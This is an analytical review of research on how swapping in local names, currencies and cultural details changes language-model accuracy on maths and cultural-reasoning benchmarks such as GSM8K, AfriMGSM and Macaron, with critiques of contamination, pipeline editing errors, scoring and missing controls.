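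The team tested six open models with five prompts: two for direct answers, two for step-by-step reasoning, and one for reasoning in drafts of at most five words per step. One prompt in each pair included a worked example. Averaged over the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13 points lower on the African version than on the original and 8.7 points lower on the Japanese version. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the original. Its largest gain was 1.3 points, on the Chinese version.

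Tomar and colleagues conclude that models with reasoning capabilities handle changes in cultural content better, but their evidence is thin. Step-by-step prompts narrowed the gap for only some models, and the study included no model that reasons at length before it answers, such as o3-mini.

The large African drop for Llama 3.1 8B is also hard to reconcile with the results of Karim and colleagues, where the same model lost 5.9 points on Somalia under stricter scoring. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Models had to put the answer after a separator, and in one published example Mixtral 8x7B wrote "8 hours for TV and 4 hours for reading" there, which the scoring program read as 8. The replacements also differ, and the drop in score depends on which details a researcher swaps in. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) also reports that local names and other details shift scores on English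 problems.

### When the swap changes the problem

A problem about 64 sai bhaji sold in boxes makes little sense, because sai bhaji is a stew of spinach and lentils. A model that ignores the meaning will still answer 8, but one that takes it into account faces a new difficulty that doesn't come from a lack of knowledge about Pakistan. Someone who knows the dish well would find the problem odder than an American would.

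Several of the errors that Karim and colleagues present as cultural have a similar cause. In one original problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip, with plane tickets at $5,000 each, and the expected answer includes two tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, the trip is a Christmas present for a "tambu man", or father-in-law. GPT-4o counted only one ticket and answered 10,400 instead of 15,400. Karim and colleagues attribute the error to difficulty with non-Western family structures. But a husband usually goes along on an anniversary trip, and he might well send his father-in-law on a trip alone, so an American version with a father-in-law could produce the same answer.

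Another problem is to count the legs of 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. The Somali version replaces the animals with "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor". Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the gorgor, a bird of prey, for a giraffe and counted four legs for it. This is a mistake about Somali vocabulary, so part of the drop in accuracy that the team attributed to cultural content comes from language.

The script also introduced errors. It changed ".75" to ". 75" and "80%" to "80 %". In a Moldovan problem, it dropped the possessive and left the pronoun unchanged, producing "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn, which took her 4 hours". In a problem about filling a pool, "$.1" per cubic foot became "HTG .1", for Haitian gourdes, and GPT-4o treated the price as 1 gourde. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model is not used to decimals in gourdes. It may instead have treated the point as the end of an abbreviation.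 Testing the same problem with "0.1" would show which explanation is right.

Such faults resemble translation noise because they lower the score on localized content even when the model knows the culture well. The known cases come from a handful of published examples, and their frequency in the full set is unknown. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) audits the changes language models make when they localize problems themselves.

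### Memorized originals

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and its test problems are probably in the training data of many models. A model trained on the problem about Lisa, Peter and their chocolate bars may have partly memorised the solution. New names could disrupt recall whether they come from Karachi or Chicago, and the score would then fall even if culture had no effect.

Memorization could also hide a drop in accuracy caused by the new cultural content. Karim and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues kept every number, so a model that recognizes a problem despite the new names can still answer correctly from memory. The measured drop could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the content.

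An example from Tomar and colleagues fits the idea of a disrupted memory. Jim watches television for 2 hours and reads for half as long, three times a week, and the problem asks for his total hours over four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B correctly answered 36. When Jim became Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, it left out the "three times a week" every time. Five cultures are unlikely to each cause the same mistake in a problem about television. The team chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

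Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) had already raised the question of memorization in *GSM-Symbolic*, without trying to make the problems foreign. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new sets. They offered contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, as one explanation. When they changed only the names, the original scores were much closer to the new ones, while changing the numbers lowered scores more.

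They also found that scores varied from set to set, with more than 12 points between the best and worst of the 50 scores for Gemma 2 9B. They took this as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores will exceed the worst by about 18 points on average. Real problems differ in difficulty, which reduces the range expected from chance, but not enough to make a 12-point spread remarkable. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on basic statistics for such tests, uses a recent paper as a case study to illustrate how results without such checks can inspire too much confidence.

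Results from newer models suggest that the earlier finding about names is more secure than the one about numbers. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 248 MGSM problems. In English, changing the numbers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 96.8% to 83.1%, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 98.0% to 94.4%. Memorization may explain part of these drops, but most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on the new English problems were arithmetic errors, so the new numbers may have been harder to work with.

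### Longer names and rarer tokens

Karim and colleagues suggest tokenization as another cause. A tokenizer splits uncommon names into more pieces, and a model has seen those pieces together less often. In their example, a problem about Amalia, Megan and Dior goes from 104 tokens to 109 in its Moldovan version. They do not claim to have shown that the extra tokens lower accuracy.

This is only partly a rival explanation. A name has many tokens because it is rare in the text used to build the tokenizer, so splitting a name into many tokens may be one way an unfamiliar culture causes errors. Length is a separate matter, because Lisa gained a surname when she became Momna Janjua, and an American surname would also have lengthened the problem. A researcher could separate the two causes by adding long, rare American names with as many tokens as the Pakistani ones.

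### A control with new but familiar names

Neither Karim and colleagues nor Tomar and colleagues compared the foreign versions with a version that was equally new but still American. Lisa and Peter could become Karen and Doug, and the chocolate bars could become cookies. The same script would have to make these changes, so that its faults with spaces and pronouns occur in both versions. The content cost then splits into two parts:

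- original score − score with familiar replacements = cost of any new wording
- score with familiar replacements − score with foreign replacements = cost of the unfamiliar culture

Only the second part supports the conclusion that a model struggles with other cultures. To test that part, a researcher would apply McNemar's test to only the two new versions.

No published study seems to have run both kinds of swap on the same maths problems. The closest substitute comes from Xu and colleagues, who also made a version of their English problems that replaced only the names of people, places and pets with others that suit English. They tested 17 models on it, with five sets of names, and the median drop was 1.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro fell by 1.7 points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.6 and Qwen 3.5 27B by 1.2. For a single model, a drop of this size is about four problems and could be chance, but 14 of the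 17 scores fell.

Four models, allowing for possible differences in version, appear in both studies:

| Average drop in points | Foreign details (Karim and colleagues) | New English names (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7 | −2.0 (a gain) |

For DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, familiar names lowered scores almost as much as foreign names, foods and currencies together. The strict scoring in the first column probably exaggerates the small remaining difference. Results for the two Gemma models differ too much for the table to support a general estimate. Gemma 2 27B loses most on English names, which no theory about foreign cultures would predict.

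The six countries in the first study allow another rough check. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the drop in scores should vary with how well the models know each country. The average drops range only from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia, with Moldova at 1.9 and the Solomon Islands at 2.3. Something common to all the swaps, such as the new wording, could account for most of the drop. But new wording alone should lower scores by about the same amount everywhere, so it does not explain the large difference between Llama 3.1 8B's African and Japanese scores in the other study.

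### Evidence on contamination from translation

A translation benchmark, *CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the missing control. It starts from 200 sentences in FLORES, a widely used translation test. GPT-5.5 replaced the people, places and organizations in each sentence with others from a chosen country, and a person who had lived there corrected the result. The team did this for 27 combinations of language and country, then had 32 open models translate the original and localized sentences into English. They scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

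Scores fell by 0.5 BLEU on average, and most models stayed within 2 points of their original score. Seed-X-PPO-7B and Aya Expanse 8B fell much further, by 9.7 and 8.9 points respectively. These two had scored highest on the original sentences, which suggests that they had learned something specific to FLORES.

Chen and colleagues looked for memorized text by counting how often translations of the localized sentences contained words found only in the original English reference. A model that recites FLORES from memory would produce many of these words. The rate was about 1% for both models, close to the rate for the others, so the team found no direct evidence of recitation. The models may instead have adapted to the style and structure of the sentences. A Chinese speaker who checked translations of sentences about China found 21 errors each for Seed-X-PPO-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, yet Seed-X scored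 4.5 BLEU higher. This matters for the maths studies because a large drop on localized content can come from overfitting to a benchmark, even when the usual sign of memorized text is missing.

The team also set the Chinese and Hindi sentences in more than one country. One resulting version is new but full of American content.

| Average change in BLEU from the original | Chinese sentences | Hindi sentences |
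|---|---|---|
| Set in the United States | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Set in the United Kingdom | −1.0 | no data |
| Set in Germany | no data | −0.3 |
| Set in India | no data | +1.0 |
| Set in China | −1.5 | no data |
| Set in Singapore | −4.3 | no data |

All these versions are equally new, so new wording alone does not explain why models did worse on Singapore than on the United States. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a US-centric bias in training data. That is plausible, but the countries differ in more than how familiar they are to the models. A translator has to convert Chinese names into Latin letters, which American names do not require in the same way. The manual check of ten models found 277 errors on sentences about China, 54 of them from this conversion, and 199 on sentences about the United States. Sentences about the United Kingdom, also a well-known country, produced 279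 errors. A single annotator was responsible for each version, so differences between annotators may also contribute.

### Newer models and local names in Arabic

No study of foreign names in English problems seems to cover the leading models of 2026. GSM8K would be a poor test for them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 95% of the problems three times in a row. The best recent evidence comes from Arabic. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, had translators put 250 MGSM problems into standard Arabic and five dialects. They then made a second version of each with local names, places, currencies and numerals. As in the English studies, the comparison stays within one language, but this swap should make the content more familiar to a model that knows the region.

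| Average accuracy, % | American details | Local details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| Jais 2 8B | 65.7 | 60.7 |
| Nile-Chat 4B | 32.8 | 27.9 |
| Atlas-Chat 2B | 25.1 | 19.9 |

None of the first three models changed significantly in any variety of Arabic. The last three, built specifically for Arabic, lost about 5 points on problems with local details. Abo Mokh and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to regional differences. But if knowing a culture helped, their scores should have risen with the swap.

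The numerals may be part of the reason. In every version except the Moroccan one, the team replaced the digits used in English with Arabic-Indic ones. The 11 models lost an average of 0.5 points in Moroccan Arabic and 1.6 to 3.3 points in the other varieties. The team reports that each kind of replacement had a slight effect on its own, so the digits are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. On the problems with details to replace, 5.6% of Gemma 4 26B's answers changed between right and wrong after the swap, although its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Some of these changes would have happened without the swap, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The team therefore had three Gemma 4 models answer each version three times. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and Arabic variety, the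 swap changed more answers than repeating the same question did. In four it changed fewer, and in one it changed the same number.

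## Maths problems in African languages with and without local names

The English and Arabic studies each swapped names and other details within one language, which fills one row of the 2×2 table. *Bridging the Culture Gap* fills both rows with the same problems. The researchers started from AfriMGSM, in which human translators put the 250 MGSM problems into 16 African languages and French. They then gave the problems local names, organizations and currencies. In one problem, a borrower takes out a loan at 2% interest a month and repays it after three months:

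| | Original content | Localized content |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Mandy owes Benedict $100 | Camari owes Julani shilingi 100 |
| **Swahili** | Mandy anadaiwa $100 na Benedict | Camari anadaiwa shilingi 100 na Julani |

A human translated the Swahili original, but a largely automatic pipeline produced both localized versions. A clumsy edit by the pipeline can lower a model's score, just as an unfamiliar name can.

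### How Mandy became Camari

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Google's Gemini reads the English problem and lists the personal names, organizations and currencies: Mandy, Benedict and "$".
2. A script looks up replacements in lists that volunteers compiled for each language. Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani, and "$" becomes "shilingi".
3. The script makes these replacements in the English problem, which gives the English version with local content.
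4. Gemini receives the original English problem, its human translation and the changed English problem. It makes the same change in the Swahili, with instructions not to retranslate the rest.
5. A script checks the result. The new text must be as long as the translation, contain all the new names and none of the old ones, and use only one currency. It must also score above 0.8 for similarity to the translation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

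If a text fails the check, the pipeline returns the human translation unchanged.

This procedure limits what the model can change, so the arithmetic should stay the same. The volunteers chose unisex names so that the pronouns would still be correct. The team did not replace foods or animals because doing so tended to produce nonsense, as when the Pakistani version of the chocolate problem described boxes of spinach stew.

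This kind of localization is shallow. A problem about baseball would still be about baseball after the names were changed. Even the names may not be very local. Standard Swahili spelling uses the letter *c* only in "ch", so Camari is a doubtful example of a local name. When Xu and colleagues asked native speakers for names, one suggested replacing Carla with Zainabu in the Swahili problems. The amounts also stay the same, so a problem can involve lending 100 Kenyan shillings at interest, which is odd because that is less than one US dollar.

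The study's loan problem is also a weak illustration of how a swap can make a model fail, because both of the answers shown are defensible. Compound interest gives 100 × 1.02³ = 106.12, and simple interest gives 100 + 3 × 2 = 106.

### Problems that stayed the same

Of the 250 test problems, 35 (14%) mention no name, organization or currency. These problems are identical in the original and localized sets, so they can't contribute to a drop in scores caused by content. If the swap lowers the score on the other 215 problems by 4 points, it will lower the score on the full set by only 3.4.

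The team argues that the fallback introduces no noise, and it does keep garbled text out of the test. But every fallback adds another identical pair, which pulls the measured effect of content towards zero. The size of this shift is unknown because the team does not report how many problems fell back.

The fallbacks are probably not a random sample either. The similarity score comes from difflib, a Python tool that can compare texts by letters or by words. The loan problem scores 0.83 when compared by words, because 24 of its 29 words stay the same. One more changed word would have lowered the score below 0.8. Short problems with many names are therefore the most likely to fail the check, and a swap changes these problems most.

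The researchers also inspected the test set themselves, and three annotators compared the pipeline with a simpler method, in which Gemini localized each English problem in a single step. The annotators judged that the pipeline replaced far more of the foreign details. They looked only at the English text and only at whether the details had changed, so they did not assess the grammar of the Amharic or Zulu. The comparison also favoured the pipeline somewhat, because the simpler prompt allowed Gemini to keep any detail that had no local equivalent.

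Results from a similar task suggest caution about the African-language edits. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the names and numbers in existing translations without rewording anything. Native speakers had to correct 67% to 72% of the results in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, but fewer than 10% in Chinese, French and Japanese. Many of the corrections may have been to misplaced brackets, and *Bridging the Culture Gap* used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro for its final data. Still, a model that often fails to find names in Yoruba sentences may also make mistakes when replacing them.

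### Opposite directions in English and in African languages

The team tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 and published the scores as bar charts without numbers. Its description gives the direction of the effect for most of them:

| Model | Effect of local details in African languages and French | Effect of local details in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | lower score | higher score |
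| LLaMA-3-70B | lower | higher |
| Aya Expanse 32B | lower | lower |
| Gemma 27B | little change | little change |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | lower | not described |
| Mistral Nemo | lower | not described |

The largest drop the team mentions is 9 points, or about 22 of 250 problems, for GPT-4o-mini. The six models and 17 languages give 102 comparisons. If about 20 answers changed in each, chance alone would produce a largest drop of 4 or 5 points, so the 9-point drop is probably not due to chance. However, the editing may have contributed as much to it as the names did.

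Local details raise the scores of GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3-70B when the problem is in English and lower them when it is in an African language. This suggests an interaction between language and content. Because the effect of local details changes direction, no change to the scoring scale would remove the interaction.

The sign of the interaction is surprising, because Ying and colleagues' "synergy" would make local content easiest in the local language, and here it seems to be harder in that language. The team does not estimate the interaction or test it for significance, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

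Editing errors could produce this pattern. The English swap only replaces words, but in Swahili Gemini edits the sentence, and any awkward result lowers the score in that cell alone. This makes the drop in score from the swap larger in Swahili without changing it in English. Translation noise usually inflates an interaction in favour of matching language and culture, but here the noise lowers the score in a matching cell, which shifts the interaction in the opposite direction.

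The scoring also differs between the two rows of the table. The team put each problem to the models with three differently worded prompts. It averaged the three results for English but reported only the best for the other languages, because some models often failed to return a number. Aya Expanse gave a non-numeric reply 7,281 times out of 12,750 with the second prompt, and LLaMA-3-70B did so 1,141 times with the third. An interaction calculated from these scores would mix the effect of the names with the effect of the scoring.

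The choice of scoring can reverse a result. The 2025 version of *Bridging the Culture Gap* averaged over the prompts in every language, and there LLaMA-3-70B did better with local details in the African languages too, so its apparent interaction disappears. The researchers also changed their prediction. In 2025 they expected models to do better with local details in the local language, but in the published version they expected English details to help, so the published drop can't count as a successful prediction.

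In English, the effect looks about the same whichever country the names come from. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the English swaps for six countries, every comparison uses the same scores on the original problems.

The team has released its localized problems, so another group could estimate the interaction properly by running all four versions of each problem that localization changed, with the same prompts and scoring. Even if it pooled all 17 languages, the group would have at most about 215 distinct problems.

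### Answers without written steps

The team instructed the models in every prompt to give only a number, with no explanation. They argue that steps are hard to extract reliably in so many languages, and that the comparison between versions matters more than the absolute scores. But a model that isn't allowed to write out its steps has to solve a multi-step problem in one go, and most attempts fail. The charts for the African languages and French only go up to about 30% for Gemma, 25% for GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3-70B, and 6% for the DeepSeek model. Even for English, they stop at 40%.

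Models do much better on the same kind of problem when they write out their steps. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 68.0% on the Swahili problems when it explained its reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B scored 89.1% on 248 of them. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is only rough because GPT-4o is larger.

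Cultural content can't lower an already low score by much. A model that solves 6% of 250 problems has 15 right answers, and losing a third of them lowers its score by only 2 percentage points. Low scores also raise doubts about what the test measures. A local name might cause errors when a model has to answer immediately but not when it can write out its reasoning first.

Changes to the prompt or answer format can affect scores more than most changes to content do. Lundin and colleagues compare their score of 68.0% for GPT-4o with an earlier 78.8%, which came from whichever prompt suited the model best. Part of the difference is because GPT-4o often wrote "$18" where their strict scoring program accepted only "18". *Bridging the Culture Gap* avoids this problem by ignoring units, which is essential in a study that replaces dollars with shillings.

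### Newer models with only the names changed

Xu and colleagues provide a check that uses written steps, newer models and more questions. They made English problems with new English names, and versions in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi with names from native speakers. Each problem has five sets of names, which makes 1,240 questions per language. The last column averages the five African languages, and a negative number is a gain.

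| Drop in accuracy after a change of names, points | English, with new English names | African languages, with local names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-OSS 20B gives 40 combinations of model and African language. The score fell in 20 of them, rose in 18 and stayed the same in two. It changed by no more than 2 points in 33 of the 40. Local names alone therefore do little to lower these models' scores, and the results do not show the general drop that *Bridging the Culture Gap* describes.

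The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Xu and colleagues changed personal, place and pet names but not currencies, had native speakers correct their templates, and told the models to reason in English. Their data cannot be used to estimate an interaction between language and names, because they never put African names into the English problems. The slightly larger drop in English may come from memorisation, since the models have probably seen the English originals far more often than the Igbo ones.

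### Fine-tuning on localized problems

*Bridging the Culture Gap* also tested whether training on localized problems makes models less sensitive to the swap. The team machine-translated problems from the GSM8K training set, kept the 1,500 best translations per language and ran them through the pipeline, which gave 25,100 localized problems. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on four kinds of data: translated problems, English problems with local details, localized problems, and all of these together. Training sets ranged from 1,000 examples to the full 25,100.

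Their measure is the score on the localized test minus the score on the translated one. They count a positive difference as robustness, although a model that does better on the localized test is still sensitive to names. A robust model would have a difference of zero. The table counts the languages with a positive difference after training on all the data together:

| Languages with a positive difference, out of 17 | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
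|---|---|---|
| Main results of the published version, with a different training size for each language | 14 | 16 |
| First version, with 1,000 examples throughout | 11 | 10 |
| Full 25,100 examples throughout | 5 | 7 |

The strong results in the first row depend on the choice of training size. The researchers explain that languages need different amounts of data, but their main table shows a positive difference for every language in which any size produced one. If each result were a coin toss, at least one of three or four sizes would give a positive difference in about 15 or 16 of the 17 languages, compared with the 14 and 16 in the study.

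The differences are also small. Each score is an average over three prompts and 250 problems, so one answer out of 750 is worth 0.13 points. Suppose the swap makes a model lose four correct answers and gain four others on each prompt. The net change is zero, but its standard error is √8, or 2.8 answers, which is 1.1 points. Averaging over three prompts reduces this to 0.65 points at best. Only four of the 34 differences in the main table for the combined data exceed 1.3 points, which is two standard errors on this optimistic estimate.

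Some of the published numbers are probably wrong. For Gemma, the four results for Hausa match those for Amharic to the second decimal, and the results for Kinyarwanda match those for Sotho in the same way. For LLaMA, training on 10,000 examples and on 25,100 gave identical results in all 17 languages and for all four kinds of data, which is very unlikely for separate training runs. The researchers also report no results from before the fine-tuning. Their data therefore do not support the claim that localized training improves robustness.

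### What models change when they localize alone

The pipeline takes its replacements from lists compiled by people. Letting a language model choose them takes less work, and *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* examines the results. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a schoolteacher translating maths problems and adapting them for local pupils. The languages were Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi for India, Urdu and Sindhi for Pakistan, and Italian and Sicilian. The 60 GSM8K problems were unusually rich in cultural detail, and the researchers recorded what happened to each detail in the 1,260 translations, 6,489 cases in all.

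The audit's labels record whether the model kept a detail, localized it, made it more general, turned it into another kind of thing or dropped it, but not whether a replacement was right. The audit therefore gives no overall failure rate, though it shows several kinds of failure.

Some replacements were from the wrong country. The prompt asked for Bengali-speaking pupils in India, but 77 of the 101 mentions of currency were in taka, the currency of Bangladesh. In Hindi, every comparable mention was in rupees. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh. The models apparently defaulted to the country most associated with Bengali instead of following the instruction.

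Others make the story incoherent. The Urdu and Sindhi versions turn an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition for Eid. Egg hunts are not an Eid custom, so a pupil in Karachi might find this stranger than a problem about Easter.

A third kind of failure, noticeable only across many problems, is that the models kept reusing the same few names. Averaged over languages and models, the entropy of personal names fell by 2.64 bits, which is like going from 60 equally common names to about ten. The models also left deeper assumptions unchanged. For example, they always kept "third-graders", although Pakistani pupils would be in Class 3.

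The models also disagreed. All three took the same kind of action on a detail in 62.5% of cases and chose the same replacement in only 33.5%. Two teams that localize the same benchmark with different models will therefore get different tests, and perhaps different estimates of how much cultural content affects scores.

Units of measurement are a particular worry in maths problems, and the models localized them in 38% of cases. If a model changes miles to kilometres in one sentence but not the next, or converts only some of the numbers, the original answer may no longer be right. The audit did not check for this, but the team plans to ask native speakers whether the reasoning still holds.

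### How failed localizations bias a content cost

Nobody has tested models on the problems from this audit, so the effect of such failures on scores can only be inferred. Some failures should increase the measured effect of cultural content, and others should reduce it.

Foreign details left in a localized problem keep it too similar to the original, which makes the measured drop in score smaller. Replacement names that a model produces often may have the same effect, because those are presumably the names it handles best. A test made up mostly of such names is weak evidence of how the model handles the rarer names that real users have. An incoherent story or a changed quantity makes the drop larger, even for a model with perfect knowledge of the culture. Using the wrong currency may not change the score, since the arithmetic is the same in taka and rupees, but the result then describes the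 wrong country.

These biases can cancel out and make the measured drop in accuracy look plausible. Suppose a model solves 80% of 250 original problems and would lose 4 points if all of them were localized well. If 60 problems remain unchanged and six of the other 190 become unsolvable, the model loses about seven answers to unfamiliar content and five to the broken problems. The measured drop is 4.9 points, close to the true 4, but two-fifths of it comes from faulty editing.

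*Bridging the Culture Gap* avoids many of these failures by using human-made lists and changing only three kinds of detail, but its pipeline makes other errors. It sometimes mistook an organization such as "Dr. Wertz's School" for a person, or replaced a school with another kind of organization. The researchers recommend changing only personal names and currencies, and they consider the data better suited to training than to uses that need exact meaning. This is a serious reservation about a test set in which unfamiliar content may lower scores by only a few points.

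A version with new but familiar names would help to show how much the editing contributes. The English studies lacked this control. The same pipeline could replace Mandy and Benedict with Karen and Doug in the Swahili text and keep the dollars. A native speaker could also localize a sample of the problems by hand, as human translators did for the Arabic problems of Abo Mokh and colleagues.

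## Macaron: reasoning templates filled in for twenty cultures

Macaron's questions require local knowledge, unlike maths problems in which only the names have been changed. A model has to know something about life in Ethiopia, Georgia or Mexico and then reason from it. Elsetohy and colleagues wrote 100 question templates, and native speakers from 20 countries filled in the blanks in both English and the local language. Because the templates are shared, the questions have the same form in every country. In MultiNRC, a set of reasoning problems by native speakers, the writers choose the form.

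### From one template to six test items

Each template has tags for the kind of reasoning it needs: mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial or multi-hop (chaining two or more inferences). It also has tags for one or more of 22 cultural aspects, such as food, funerals or naming. One template for the aspect "objects and units" reads "In [CULTURE] traditional measurements, how many [UNIT] equal one [LARGER UNIT]?" The table shows invented examples of this template for two countries.

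| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | In Japanese traditional measurements, how many gō equal one shō? | 日本の伝統的な計量では、何合が一升ですか。 |
| **China** | In Chinese traditional measurements, how many liang equal one jin? | 在中国传统计量中，多少两等于一斤？ |

The gō is a measure for rice and sake, and ten gō make one shō. The jin is a unit of weight that traditionally contained 16 liang. For each question, the annotator also writes four answer options, one of them correct. The correct option goes into a true statement ("Ten gō equal one shō") and a wrong one into a false statement ("Eight gō equal one shō"). Each scenario has a multiple-choice question, a true statement and a false statement in each of two languages, for a total of six test items.

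Two annotators per country wrote the questions in English, and each translated their own. Elsetohy and colleagues asked them for everyday knowledge rather than tourist clichés or obscure trivia. The wrong options had to come from the same culture, so that a model couldn't rule them out as foreign. Annotators could skip templates that made no sense in their country. The dataset includes 1,977 of 2,000 possible scenarios, which gives 11,862 test items.

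Three more native speakers per country then answered every multiple-choice question in the local language without seeing the original annotations. All three chose the same option on 87.0% of the questions for South Africa and 94.8% of those for China, with the other countries in between. The team revised questions that a majority found wrong or ambiguous.

### Same form, different facts

Two questions built from the same template can differ in difficulty. Japanese cooks still measure rice in gō, so the Japanese answer is everyday knowledge. China changed the jin to 10 liang in 1959, so both the old and new numbers probably appear many times in a model's training data, and the model has to use the word "traditional" to choose between them.

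The number of facts a solver needs can differ too. In another template, the solver has to count the provinces that are smaller than a given one. South Africa has nine provinces and Turkey has 81, so if the annotators use the whole country, the solver needs eight comparisons for South Africa and 80 for Turkey.

Annotators filled each template only once per country. If models do badly on the version for Turkey, the cause could be limited knowledge of Turkey or the annotator's choice of a hard fact. Having several annotators fill each template for the same country would show how much difficulty varies within that country.

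### Forty cells out of 420

Macaron fills the right-hand column of the 2×2 table of language and content, which holds localized content in English and in the target language. It covers 20 countries, which gives 20 separate estimates of how much performance on localized content drops from English to the target language.

No annotator filled in Macaron's templates for the United States or Britain, so the benchmark cannot measure how much scores fall when questions move away from the usual baseline of American or British content, or how that change interacts with language. For example, a model that loses 5 points when South African questions switch from English to Zulu might lose 5 points or 15 when American questions make the same switch.

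The drop in scores from English to the local language is also hard to compare between countries. Amharic occurs only with Ethiopian content and Italian only with Italian content, so a larger drop in Amharic could come from the language or from the topics. A full design with 20 cultures and 21 languages, counting English, would have 420 cells, of which Macaron fills 40. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, ask about one culture in another culture's language.

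Adding an American column of 100 questions would be cheap. The team paid annotators $9 for ten completed items, including the translation. At that rate, the questions would cost $90, and translating them into all 20 languages would cost at most $1,800. The estimate of the interaction would still be uncertain because it would rest on only those 100 American questions.

Elsetohy and colleagues write that the design separates reasoning skill, cultural aspect and language "by construction". This is true of language within each country, but reasoning skill and cultural aspect are only labels on the templates. The seven kinds of reasoning and 22 aspects have 154 possible combinations, more than there are templates, and a template about counting wedding gifts differs from one about surnames in both reasoning and aspect.

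### The language cost in 21 sets of results

The team tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three of them both with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), giving 21 sets of results. No scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026. In the table, "open-weight" means that anyone can download the model.

| Multiple-choice accuracy, % | English | Local language | Language cost, points |
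|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models with thinking (3) | 82.4 | 81.1 | 1.3 |
| Other closed models (6) | 78.1 | 75.8 | 2.3 |
| Open-weight models (12) | 60.4 | 53.6 | 6.8 |

Elsetohy and colleagues conclude that models with thinking come close to parity between English and local languages. The individual scores suggest a different reading:

| Multiple-choice accuracy, % | English | Local language | Language cost, points |
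|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 89.5 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8 | 87.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 87.5 | 88.3 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 70.1 | 65.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 76.2 | 75.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 5.6 |
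| Aya Expanse 8B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 4.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 54.8 | 40.9 | 13.9 |

Closed models with thinking scored 1.3 points lower on average in the local languages than in English, but only because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two scored 0.2 points higher on average in the local languages. That is no real advantage, because if a model's result differs between the two languages on a tenth of the scenarios, the standard error of the difference between its scores is about 0.7 points.

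The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is suspicious. With thinking, its score fell by 10 points in English and 14 in the local languages. It fell from 89.8% to 62.8% on questions about Italy, and from 95.5% to 76.5% on those about India. Thinking is unlikely to destroy that much knowledge of Italy, so the scoring program probably missed some answers. It looked for the answer on the last line of the reply, so a reply that broke off early would count as wrong. Elsetohy and colleagues checked for such failures and found almost none, but they report error rates only for runs without thinking. If lost answers are the cause, the 4.2 points are weak evidence about the model's command of the languages.

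Comparing the same model with and without thinking is a better test of whether thinking helps. With thinking, the language gap fell from 5.6 points to 0.6 for DeepSeek V3.1, stayed near zero for Gemini 3 Flash and rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of only 1.1 points without thinking. The small gaps therefore seem to come mainly from the models' strength, although thinking may have helped DeepSeek.

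Among the small open-weight models, strength doesn't fully explain how many points a model lost. Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built for many languages, lost 4.0 points, while InternLM3 8B, with a similar English score, lost 13.9.

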